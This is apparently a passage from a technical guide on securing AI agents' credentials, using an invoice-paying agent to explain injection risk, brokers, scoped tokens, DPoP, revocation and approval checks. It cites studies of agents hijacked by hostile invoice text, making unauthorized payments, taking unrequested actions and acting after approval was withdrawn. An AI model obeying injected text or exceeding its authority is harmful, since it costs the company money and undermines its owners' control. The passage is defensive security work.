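A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if attackers make few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic once measured a rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker, a figure that it describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At the 0.21% rate from OpenAI's test of Astra, it is about 19% for 100 attempts and about 50% for 330.

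Real attempts are not independent, so the formula exaggerates how fast the risk grows. For Opus 4.5, it predicts that a 4.7% rate will grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. (The match with the earlier 63% is a coincidence.) One likely explanation is that the model is weak in some scenarios and resists firmly in others, where further attempts achieve little. A rate that rises from 4.7% to 63% is still a serious problem.

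A hundred attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, produce one success on average, even if the attempts are dependent and the successes come in clusters. Clusters may be worse for defenders, because text that deceives one company's agent will probably deceive other agents that run the same model.

Repeated attempts also take little effort. An attacker can send a hundred emails to one company or spread them across a hundred companies, and a failed attempt may look like an ordinary invoice with some odd text in it. If a company notices and blocks the sender, the attacker can use another address.

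TechRepublic warns that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in test environments and do not predict real breaches. Most suppliers never attack anyone, and the test attacks are stronger than most criminals' first efforts. The rates are more useful for comparing possible losses. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.21% of the time. If the agent's credential can pay out at most $18,400, each attempt costs the company about $39 on average. If the credential can empty an account holding $2 million, the average is $4,200. An attacker has reason to try in either case, but the narrower credential reduces the expected loss more than a hundredfold without any improvement in the model.

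### Treating the model's choice as untrusted

The resulting design rule is to treat the model's choices as untrusted and limit what they can cause. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells such limits, state a strict version. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and they require that the agent still cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it. AP2's designers similarly treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. In a security document quoted by Louck and colleagues, they call preventing prompt injection "infeasible".

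Under the rule, the accounts-payable agent's payment limit has to be enforced outside the agent. If the company only wrote in the agent's instructions that it must never pay more than $20,000, hostile text in an invoice could override that instruction, because both enter the same stream of text. If Bank A refuses any larger payment made with the agent's credential, nothing in the invoice can change the limit. A separate program between the agent and the bank can also enforce the limit, provided that it runs fixed code and the agent cannot alter or bypass it.

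OpenAI's tests suggest that written instructions alone reduce unauthorized transactions but don't eliminate them. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. For Astra, the policy reduced the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should produce fewer errors. Still, a company expects its bank to apply a payment limit every time, and neither model was that reliable in these tests, even with the policy.

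Much of the software for building agents leaves developers to set these limits. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none restricts a hijacked agent by default. They ran the attack on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules do somewhat better because they require each token to specify the server it is for.

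The rule confines a deceived agent to the actions its credential permits, but some of those actions may be harmful. An agent with a credential for paying suppliers can still pay the wrong one, and a person can approve a proposal that still contains hostile text. Developers therefore need to measure separately how often a model makes a bad choice and how often that choice takes effect. Training and filters can make bad choices less frequent, and the credential's limits reduce how many take effect.

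## How is a short-lived, narrow credential issued and used?

A company that does not trust its model's choices needs ordinary software to decide which credentials the agent gets. For step 6 of the invoice job, that software has to supply a token that permits a payment from Bank A and stops working soon afterward. In Hartman's draft, the platform identifies the agent program, a policy service decides whether to grant its request, a separate service issues the token, and the bank checks the token when the agent uses it. Most of these parts come from older standards.

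### Identifying the program

If the company gave the agent a password for requesting tokens, a thief could steal the password instead of a token. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of specifications that avoids the need for this first secret by giving a running program a workload identity, based on what the platform has verified about the program.

In Hartman's design, software called SPIRE checks that the machine belongs to the company's platform and that the process asking for an identity is the accounts-payable agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists further evidence a platform can check, such as whether anyone has altered the software and where it is running. Riskier deployments may need several independent kinds of evidence. If the checks succeed, the agent's code receives a short-lived certificate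 and a matching private key. Hartman's certificate lasts one hour by default, and the agent has to pass the checks again to get another.

The certificate identifies a program, but it can't show whether that program has just read an invoice containing malicious instructions. It also doesn't reliably identify the model the program uses. Sweeney (2026) notes in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that a credential stays valid if the agent's operator replaces one model with another.

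Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials. Instead, the agent's code can attach a token to a request after the model has chosen a tool. The token never enters the model's text, so hostile instructions cannot make the model repeat it. This works only if none of the model's tools can read the token where the code stores it, whereas PocketOS's agent found its token in a file.

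### Requesting access

At 10:00 the agent's code sends the policy service a signed request that specifies Bank A, the paying account, the action "create payment" and a lifetime of ten minutes. The policy service checks the request against the company's rules and the agent's past behavior. It can approve the request, refuse it or refer it to a person. It can also grant less than the agent asked for, such as access to one account instead of all of them. Hartman specifies that an automatic approval should take less than 10 milliseconds.

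The request also contains a justification, perhaps "Pay Norwood's October invoice." Hartman forbids the policy service to consider it, because the agent supplies it and a malicious document may have manipulated the agent. An attacker who can make the agent request a payment can also make it give a convincing reason, such as that the treasurer approved the payment by phone. The company keeps the justification only so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened.

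This rule leaves some risk even if developers follow it, though Hartman claims it leaves none. In the same draft, the person who reviews a referred request sees the justification, so persuasive text may influence the reviewer even though it can't influence the policy service.

Ignoring the justification also has a drawback, because a genuine invoice and a forged one can lead to identical requests, which the policy service will treat alike. The company can get better evidence from records that the agent cannot edit. For example, it could require every payment request to cite a purchase order and have the policy service look up the order directly.

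### What the token contains

If the policy service approves the request, it signs its decision and sends it to the issuing service. The issuing service can reach the vault where the company keeps its long-lived credentials, but it accepts only signed decisions and makes none of its own. It uses the credential for Bank A to obtain a short-lived token from the bank, then erases its copy of the credential from memory. The agent's code receives the token, which might contain the following:

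```json
{
  "iss": "bank-a-token-server",
  "sub": "treasurer",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-payable-agent/session-7" },
  "aud": "bank-a-payment-service",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": 1791367800,
  "jti": "b7e41c90",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-public-key" }
}
```

This format is called a JSON Web Token. The issuer signs the contents, so Bank A can detect any change to them. Anyone who obtains the token can usually read the contents, because signing does not hide them.

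| Field | Meaning | What Bank A should check |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer, the server that created the token | The signature comes from a server the bank trusts |
| `sub` | Subject, the person on whose behalf the agent acts | The treasurer may make payments from this account |
| `act` | Acting party, the program using her authority | This agent may act for her |
| `aud` | Audience, the one service for which the token is valid | The name matches the service that received the token |
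| `scope` | The permitted action | The request is for that action |
| `exp` | Expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:10 UTC on October 7, 2026 | The time has not passed |
| `jti` | Unique identifier | Nobody has already used the token, if the bank accepts each one only once |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | The sender holds the matching private key |

This scope permits payments in general, although a more detailed one could also specify Norwood and the $18,400.

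### Acting for the treasurer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a way for a program to trade one token for another that suits its next task. The `act` field comes from this standard. In the example, the issuing service sends two tokens to Bank A's token server. One represents the treasurer, whose long-term approval the company keeps in the vault, and the other represents the agent. The server checks both tokens and returns a new one that names the treasurer and the agent.

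If the issuing service sends only the treasurer's token, Bank A cannot distinguish the agent from the treasurer. The standard's term for this is impersonation. NIST criticizes shared passwords for the same loss of accountability.

Bank A can check the agent's token only if it trusts the system that issued it. When different servers control access, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-step exchange. The agent first trades its current token for a signed grant that the other server will accept, then presents the grant to that server to get an access token. The company has to establish this trust in advance, separately with Bank A and Bank B.

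They also have to agree on which field in the token identifies the agent. Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another draft, uses `client_id` only for the registered software and identifies the agent in `act`. If thousands of agents run the same registered software, a bank that reads only `client_id` might not be able to tell them apart.

An exchange does not tie the new token to the old one. If Bank A cancels the treasurer's token at 10:03, the agent's token may keep working until 10:10, because Jones and colleagues leave it to each system whether to pass on a cancellation. The server should authenticate whoever requests an exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

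Sweeney describes another weakness, reported to the standard's working group in February 2026. A compromised program could combine a token for the treasurer from one task with an agent's token from another, and the server would return a correctly signed token for a delegation that never happened. For example, if the treasurer authorized a payroll agent at 9:00, an attacker might pair her token from that task with the accounts-payable agent's token. An optional field in the standard, `may_act`, can limit who may act for her, which would block some of these combinations. Sweeney goes further and requires a signed receipt for each delegation, linking the new token to the one it came from.

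### One bank per token

When a program requests a token, the resource indicators standard (RFC 8707) lets it specify the service where it will use the token. The issuer can then set the token's audience to that service. Token exchange has a similar parameter for the service's address and another for its name.

Requesting one token for several services can give an agent more access than it needs. Under the exchange standard, a token for *s* scopes at *t* services permits every combination, or *s* × *t* kinds of access. If the agent requests one token to read balances and create payments at Bank A and Bank B, the token would permit 2 × 2 = 4 kinds of access, including creating payments from Bank B, which the invoice job doesn't require. Three separate tokens would cover only the access the job needs: reading balances at Bank A, reading balances at Bank B and creating payments from Bank A.

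A compromised service could copy a token it receives and try it elsewhere. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each token to its intended audience can prevent this, but say that many organizations have found such limits too cumbersome. They consider it more robust to tie each token to a key.

### Binding the token to a key

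DPoP (RFC 9449) is one way to make a sender-constrained token. The agent's code creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and includes the public key in its token request. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token, as in the `cnf` field above.

At 10:02 the agent's code sends Bank A the payment request, the token and a short proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. Bank A verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the one in the token, that the proof is recent, and that it belongs to this request and this token. A contractor who finds the token in a log cannot produce a valid proof without the private key.

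The proof does not cover the body of the request, which in the example contains the payee and the amount. It shows that the holder of the agent's key signed a request to Bank A's payment address, but not that the holder signed a payment of $18,400 to Norwood. Encryption normally protects the body on its way to the bank, but if the company decrypts traffic at an intermediate server, an attacker there could change the payee without invalidating the proof. Kasselman and colleagues describe another method, HTTP message signatures, which can also cover the body. The additional work seems justified for payments.

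DPoP also works only if the bank checks the proof. Fett and colleagues warn that a service unfamiliar with DPoP would probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. The company can test this by sending Bank A a harmless request that includes the token but no proof. The bank should reject it.

An attacker who can run code inside the agent's program can sign proofs with the agent's key. The attacker could also prepare proofs dated in the future and steal them along with the token, unless the bank requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that it issued recently. Dantuluri and Sundi found a similar limit in tests of their own broker, where a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity.

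If every check succeeds, Bank A accepts the payment. The token expires at 10:10, whether or not the agent has used it. Hartman's design does not allow renewal, so to pay another invoice the agent has to prove its identity again and make a new request.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

The accounts-payable agent may delegate part of its work, such as comparing Norwood's invoice with the purchase order, to a helper agent. The helper needs to read only a few ledger records for this task. If the accounts-payable agent shares its own token, the helper gets all of that agent's access. Token exchange can produce a narrower token, but it requires a call to the issuer, and the standard does not guarantee that access shrinks at each step.

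Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. No holder can remove a restriction. Macaroons achieve this with a chain of signatures. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes the first signature from the token's identifier:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a text in a way that nobody can practically reverse. To add the restriction "Norwood's records only", the agent computes a new signature, using the old one as the key:

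*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "Norwood's records only")

The agent gives the helper the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The helper can add another restriction, such as an expiry of 10:05, by computing *s*₂ from *s*₁. It cannot remove the first restriction, because it would need *s*₀ to produce a valid signature without that restriction. The ledger service has *K*, so it can recompute the chain and enforce every restriction in it.

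A service that knows *K* could also create tokens itself. Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures, which a service can verify but not forge. Either way, the receiving service has to support the token format, which the company can arrange more easily for its own ledger service than for Bank A.

Restricting a token without contacting the issuer is fast, but the issuer then doesn't know which narrower copies exist, so canceling one is harder. The Sweeney draft therefore requires a central server to check that each delegated token permits strictly less than the one it came from. If the user revokes a token, the server must cancel it within one second and every token derived from it within five. These times are requirements, not measured results.

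Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also issues each narrower token itself. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. However, Dantuluri and Sundi built both the broker and the attacks, and the average of 1.5 mostly reflects how small they made the helpers' tasks, so a helper whose task is "accounts payable" would still have broad access.

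Each token is narrowed separately, so an agent that holds several can combine the access they give. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegations among agents can branch and merge. If one agent gives a helper agent access to a mailbox and another gives it access to a ledger, the helper can carry text between the mailbox and the ledger, even though both tokens are narrow.

### Three ways for a broker to provide access

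The policy service, issuing service and vault together form a credential broker. Hartman's draft, CB4A, describes three ways a broker can give an agent access to another system. The broker can make the call itself, obtain a short-lived token for the agent, or lend the agent a long-lived key and revoke it afterward.

| | Broker makes the call | Broker issues a short-lived token | Broker lends a long-lived key |
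|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: what the agent holds | No credential for the target system | A temporary token | The real key, until the broker revokes it |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request for each token | None, by Hartman's rating |
| Compatibility | Any system whose requests the broker can handle | Systems that support short-lived tokens | Any system, though safe use requires a way to revoke keys |
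| What a compromised agent can do | Whatever the broker lets through | Whatever the token permits until it expires | Whatever the key permits until revocation succeeds |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever the target system supports them. The draft's examples are Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, GitHub, and general token exchange, but no banks. The company's old ledger does not support short-lived tokens, so the broker would have to make the calls to it.

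For payments, there is a good case for having the broker make the calls even if Bank A can issue short-lived tokens. A broker that forwards the request can check the payee and the amount, so it can reject a payment of $184,000 when the invoice is for $18,400. It couldn't do this if it only issued tokens, because the payment request wouldn't pass through it. The extra network hop adds relatively little delay, since Dantuluri and Sundi estimate that each use of the model takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. In Sweeney's design, the server makes the call for most services and returns only the response. The main drawback of this approach is that the company has to maintain software that can parse each bank's requests.

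The agent must also be unable to bypass the broker. If the broker makes the calls, the company can block every direct connection from the agent to Bank A. If the agent calls the bank with a token, the company has to leave that connection open and inspect its traffic. Hartman also recommends comparing the target system's records with the broker's. A payment in Bank A's records that matches no token in the broker's log suggests that someone used another credential.

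The draft has no official standing. Hartman submitted it as an individual on March 29, 2026. Its only known version was due to expire on September 30, and it has no known successor. Sweeney's July draft describes CB4A as the closest design to its own and adds rules for delegation, consent and revocation, but does not claim to replace it. Kasselman and colleagues' draft covers agent identity more broadly, and according to Sweeney, a working group has discussed adopting it. Token exchange and DPoP are published standards, so a company can rely on them with more confidence than on any draft's way of combining them.

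### A broker worth attacking

A broker holds the company's secrets in one place, and Hartman rates a takeover of the issuing service as critical, the draft's highest rating. The service must briefly hold the real credential in memory to obtain a token, an exposure Hartman concedes is unavoidable.

Separating the policy service from the issuing service helps only if the attacker takes over the policy service. An attacker who controls the issuing service can bypass the code that checks for an approval.

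Other measures limit the damage. Hartman recommends restricting the issuing service's outgoing connections, which would make it harder for a malicious library like the one in LiteLLM to send secrets to an attacker. The company can also run a separate issuing service for each bank, so that a break-in at one service does not expose the other. If Bank A caps the total daily payments made with the company's own credential, the cap also applies to a thief who steals that credential from the vault.

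The credentials for the five systems in the example are probably still safer with a broker than with an agent that reads invoices. The advantage is less certain if one broker serves every department, because a single break-in could expose all their credentials.

A broker can also fail without being attacked. Hartman requires it to stop issuing credentials if the policy service, issuing service, vault or log becomes unavailable. The draft describes the broker as a single point of failure only when the broker makes the calls itself, but an agent that uses short-lived tokens also needs the broker to get each new one. If the broker fails at 10:00 and tokens last ten minutes, no agent can use Bank A after 10:10.

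A short delay is unlikely to matter for Norwood's invoice, but it could matter for a payroll due that day. Staff might then give the agent a permanent key to get the payments out and forget to revoke it. Hartman lists such workarounds among the threats and provides an emergency procedure instead. Two people must authorize it. It bypasses the policy service for 30 minutes by default, with a log entry and a mandatory review afterward.

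### Refresh tokens

As with the tokens stolen from Drift, a short-lived access token offers little protection if a refresh token is also available. An agent that can use the refresh token to get new access tokens has permanent access in practice, even though each access token expires on time.

Jones and colleagues say that a server will typically not issue a refresh token when a program trades one temporary credential for another. The server may issue one if the program needs access after the original credential expires, for instance while the user is away. An agent that checks balances at six every morning is one such program.

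DPoP makes a stolen refresh token harder to use. If a program has no credentials of its own, the server has to bind the refresh token to the program's key. Programs that have credentials already have to authenticate when they use a refresh token. Neither rule stops someone who controls the agent's code from using the token.

Sweeney proposes keeping refresh tokens in the vault and giving agents only short-lived tokens, which still allows the morning balance check. Sweeney contrasts this with another 2026 draft, by Zhu, that would give agents refresh tokens so that they can work while the user is offline. For an agent that reads invoices from outsiders, the vault is the safer place for refresh tokens, and the agent can do its work without holding them.

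However, keeping the refresh token in the vault achieves little if the policy service approves every request, because an agent that can get a payment token at any time still has standing access. The policy service's rules have to tie each token to a piece of work. For example, the company could allow only one payment token per invoice, and only if the invoice is in the ledger, unpaid, and matches a purchase order.

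## What does expiry prevent, and how long should a credential last?

The ten-minute lifetime of the payment token in the example was arbitrary. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, but the agent has to request tokens more often, and a slow payment may still be under way when its token expires. To choose a lifetime, the company needs to estimate how much a stolen credential could cost.

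### A limit on the loss

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or until revocation takes effect, whichever happens first. Let *T* be the lifetime left at the moment of the theft, and let *D* be the time until revocation takes effect, including the time it takes anyone to notice. The thief then has min(*T*, *D*) in which to spend. If the credential permits spending at a rate of at most *r*, and the bank enforces a cumulative cap of *C*, then

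loss ≤ min(*C*, *r* × min(*T*, *D*))

Suppose a thief copies a ten-minute token at a random moment. On average, half of its lifetime is left, so *T* averages five minutes. A permanent key never expires, so only *D* limits the thief. If the company takes 20 days to notice the theft and then revokes the key at once, the thief has 28,800 minutes, which is 5,760 times as long.

Real thefts don't happen at random moments in a token's lifetime. A contractor who reads yesterday's log finds only expired tokens, while malicious code inside the agent's program can copy a token as it arrives and use it for nearly the full ten minutes. If that code stays in the program, it can copy each new token too, so *T* is the time until someone removes the code, and the lifetime of each token hardly matters.

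A thief can also do great damage in five minutes. If Bank A accepts one $9,000 payment a second, the thief can make 300 payments in that time, totaling $2.7 million. An account holding $2 million would be empty in under four minutes, so the company would lose as much as it would with a permanent key.

Expiry therefore needs to be combined with a spending cap. In the table's scenario, the same thief makes $9,000 payments as fast as the bank accepts them. A cap of $20,000 a day limits the thief to two payments a day.

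| Stolen credential | No cap | Cap of $20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key, revoked after 20 days | The whole balance | About $360,000 |
| Ten-minute token with five minutes left | $2.7 million, or the whole balance if that is less | $18,000 |

Expiry and a spending cap work much better together than either does alone. The bank has to count all the agent's payments toward one cap, because a separate cap for each token would reset whenever the agent got a new one. A daily cap also resets at midnight, so someone who steals a token at 11:58 p.m. could spend two days' allowance.

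The same reasoning applies to reading, with records in place of dollars. If the ledger holds 50,000 records and its API returns 500 a second, a thief can copy all of them in 100 seconds. Cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to ten minutes would probably save none of them, but limiting how many records each token can read would protect the rest.

### An agent that can request new tokens

Expiry does little to restrain a manipulated agent whose software can renew its tokens. In Microsoft's login system, an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes, but the refresh token used to obtain new ones can last 14 days or more (Mohammad, 2024, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*). In the formula, *T* therefore has to be how long the agent can keep obtaining tokens.

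Shortening a payment token's lifetime from ten minutes to one would do little to stop an attack through a hostile invoice, because the invoice reaches the model just when the company is most likely to issue such a token. A policy service that checks each invoice against a purchase order protects better against this attack.

Ending a permission early can still help if it separates reading risky text from making payments. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and describes one system, PORTICO, that addresses "lingering authority", meaning permission that outlasts the part of the task that needed it. PORTICO withdraws each token as soon as that part is complete. If the agent loses its payment token once Norwood's payment has gone through, text in the next email cannot make it use that token again.

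Withdrawing permissions early also limits mistakes. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took benign but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, with no attacker involved. An agent that tries to clean up a ledger without being asked is less of a problem if its permission to write there has already ended.

### Services that miss a revocation

Revoking a token works only if the receiving service is notified or checks the token's status. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for revoking a token. It requires issuers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends this for access tokens, because revoking an access token depends on how the receiving service checks it.

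Bank A could ask the issuer about every token it receives, and would then learn of a cancellation at the next request. It could instead check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This offline check is faster and works even when the issuer is unavailable, but it accepts a cancelled token until the token expires. *Revoking Access*, an online guide to OAuth, explains that the company must then wait for existing tokens to expire and block requests for new ones. A service that can store extra data can also receive a list of cancelled tokens and check it each time.

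It also matters which token the company cancels. If the company cancels only the access token, the refresh token may remain valid, and the agent can use it to get another access token. If the company cancels only the refresh token and the issuer can't cancel access tokens, the current access token works until it expires. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, would let an administrator cancel all of one user's tokens with a single request to the issuer. The company could use it at each bank if the treasurer's account were compromised.

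Microsoft has tried both shorter lifetimes and faster revocation. Its access tokens last an hour by default. In Microsoft's example, Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, might take up to an hour to detect that a user's account had been deleted. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that shorter lifetimes made the company's services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk.

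Microsoft then built a system in which the issuer and the receiving services notify each other of important changes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the system's general release to January 2022. When an administrator disables an account, the issuer notifies services such as Exchange, which then reject the user's tokens before they expire. This is usually almost immediate, but Microsoft warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. A change to someone's group membership can take up to a day to take effect.

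Programs that use this system get tokens that last up to 28 hours. Microsoft says the longer lifetime does not weaken security, because events, rather than a timer, now end access. This is persuasive for events software can detect, such as a disabled account or changed password, but less so for a theft nobody notices. A 28-hour token stolen at a random moment has 14 hours left on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Microsoft's location rules can stop some thieves by rejecting tokens from unapproved networks, but they can't stop a deceived agent, which sends its requests from its usual network. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also cautions that longer lifetimes "Aren’t Necessarily Good".

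### Using a token once

Bank A can make a token single-use by recording its identifier and rejecting any later request that contains it. A copy of the token found in a log one second after the payment would then be useless. The bank only has to store the identifier until the token expires, so short lifetimes keep the list of stored identifiers small.

A thief who uses a single-use token before the agent does can still make a payment. The agent's own payment then fails, which at least gives the company a reason to investigate. Single use also doesn't prevent a second payment if the issuer will supply another token for the same purpose. Even without a thief, an agent that doesn't know whether its payment went through could request another token and pay twice.

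### A payment with no answer

The eight steps of the invoice job may take longer than ten minutes, particularly if a person has to approve the payment. Requesting a new token for each step is safer than issuing one that lasts all day. The payment token's ten minutes then begin when the agent is ready to pay, not when it opens the invoice. The policy service can also check again at each request that the invoice is unpaid and the approval still stands.

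Expiry prevents new requests with that token, but it doesn't cancel a payment that the bank has already accepted. Suppose the agent's code sends the $18,400 payment at 10:09:58. The connection fails before Bank A replies, and the token expires two seconds later. The bank may have paid Norwood or may never have received the request. Norwood could receive $36,800 if the agent gets a new token and creates a new payment, or nothing if the agent gives up.

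The usual solution is a transaction identifier, also called an idempotency key. The company's software creates it before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. When the agent gets a new token and retries the payment, Bank A looks for an earlier payment with the same identifier. If it finds one, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise, it makes the payment.

The identifier has to be tied to the approved payment rather than the token, because a retry after expiry uses a different token. Fixed code should create the identifier, since a model might generate a new one for each attempt.

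Retries are a known weak point in payment systems for agents. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined four protocols, including Google's AP2, with a program that searches for sequences of events that break a security rule. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. They list retries, simultaneous sessions and reusable credentials among the causes of such problems, in which every step can be valid while the overall result is wrong. The inconsistencies are mostly flaws in the protocols' written rules, and they confirmed ten representative ones with working code or other concrete tests.

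### How often agents repeat a request

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when they can't tell whether an action succeeded. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and made the outcome uncertain in four ways. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58.0% when the confirmation was lost, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous reply and 24.0% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

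These figures show that a payment system has to be designed to handle repeated requests. They don't measure errors by the agents, because repeating a request is often reasonable. They also don't measure how often real banks fail to reply, because the researchers created the uncertainty deliberately.

Single-use tokens did not prevent duplicates in these tests. The issuer rejected every attempt to reuse an old token, but it supplied a new one for every equivalent request. The agent thus reused the same approval with a new token each time, which Xu and colleagues call semantic replay.

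CapLease keeps a permanent record of each approval and how many times the agent may act on it. Each record is tied to a specific action and a specific confirmation by the user. Norwood could send two genuine invoices for $18,400, and the treasurer could approve each one separately, but CapLease would match a second request under the first approval to the existing record. Before the agent's software contacts the bank, CapLease marks the approval as in use and assigns a transaction identifier. If the software crashes, it resumes with the same identifier.

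CapLease allowed no duplicate transactions in the main tests, or in 12,000 further tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the software at awkward moments. A simpler system that kept the same records on a server did equally well, so the protection comes from the records, not from a new kind of token. It also depends on the bank, since duplicates occurred when the receiving service ignored the transaction identifier.

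The software must also recognize when two differently worded requests mean the same thing, such as one for "$18,400" and one for "18400.00 USD". Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. The remaining misses matter less if the bank caps total spending.

### The gap between approval and payment

A system can check permission correctly and still act wrongly if something changes between the check and the action. Suppose the treasurer approves Norwood's payment at 10:00, and the agent gets a token that lasts until 10:10. At 10:02 she learns that the boxes arrived damaged and withdraws her approval. At 10:03 the agent sends the payment. The token is genuine and has not expired, and Bank A can't tell that she has withdrawn her approval.

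*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. In one of these, a user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and the agent ran the new version.

In the other 12 advisories, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, one product showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. A shorter lifetime might have prevented some of the other five failures, but none of these 12, because the mismatch existed from the start. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show what can go wrong but not how common each failure is.

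Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice when they lose permission during a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The service did not check whether the change was still authorized. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorized change.

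| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's filters refused some of its requests. The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the models, since they had no way to discover some of the changes. The last column is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and rarely went wrong, while Sonnet checked in only 12 and usually went wrong. A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but an owner can always withdraw approval after the model's last check.

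In a separate test, agents fixed bugs and tried to publish the corrected code. The owner withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. A publishing service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all 12 unauthorized publications by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet. A service that also checked the approval accepted none, which follows from the design because the service applied the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to judge the outcome. The agents' next actions are more informative. In 11 of 12 cases, they published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions told them to.

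### One complete approval

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization, which requires at least one complete and current approval to cover the exact action at the moment it becomes permanent. For Norwood's payment, the approval must still be in force and specify this payee and this amount. The facts behind it, such as Norwood's bank details, must not have changed. Any earlier steps it requires must be complete, and the task must not have been cancelled.

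A single approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose the treasurer approves a payment to Norwood's old account. Staff then enter a new account in the supplier master file, and the financial controller approves a payment to it but withdraws the approval an hour later. A badly written program might check separately whether any approval is in force, finding the treasurer's, and whether any approval matches the current bank details, finding the controller's. Both checks would pass even though no approval for the new account is in force. This combination appeared only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the advisories.

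One complete approval is enough, even if another has lapsed. A company that requires two people to approve a payment therefore has to define their signatures as parts of a single approval, because otherwise either signature would be enough.

The company also needs to choose carefully which facts an approval depends on. If it ties Norwood's payment to the whole supplier master file, a new phone number for another supplier will block it. In one set of tests, approvals tied only to the relevant facts let all nine harmless cases through, while approvals tied to every change in the service blocked all nine.

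The final check and the action have to be a single operation, so that nothing can change between them. In the company's own ledger, the database can check the approval and record the change together. This is harder with Bank A, because the company holds the approval and the bank holds the money. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a short-lived credential that can be used only once, for one exact action. The company's approval service issues it after a last check, and the bank uses it up as it makes the payment. Withdrawing the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued, so the payment may still go through if the treasurer has a change of mind before the reservation expires.

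CommitGate, the software that selects a complete approval, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to run the check than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole process, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for paying an invoice, though a bank across the internet would take longer to respond than the nearby machines in the test. The larger obstacle is that the bank would have to accept such reservations.

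### Choosing a lifetime

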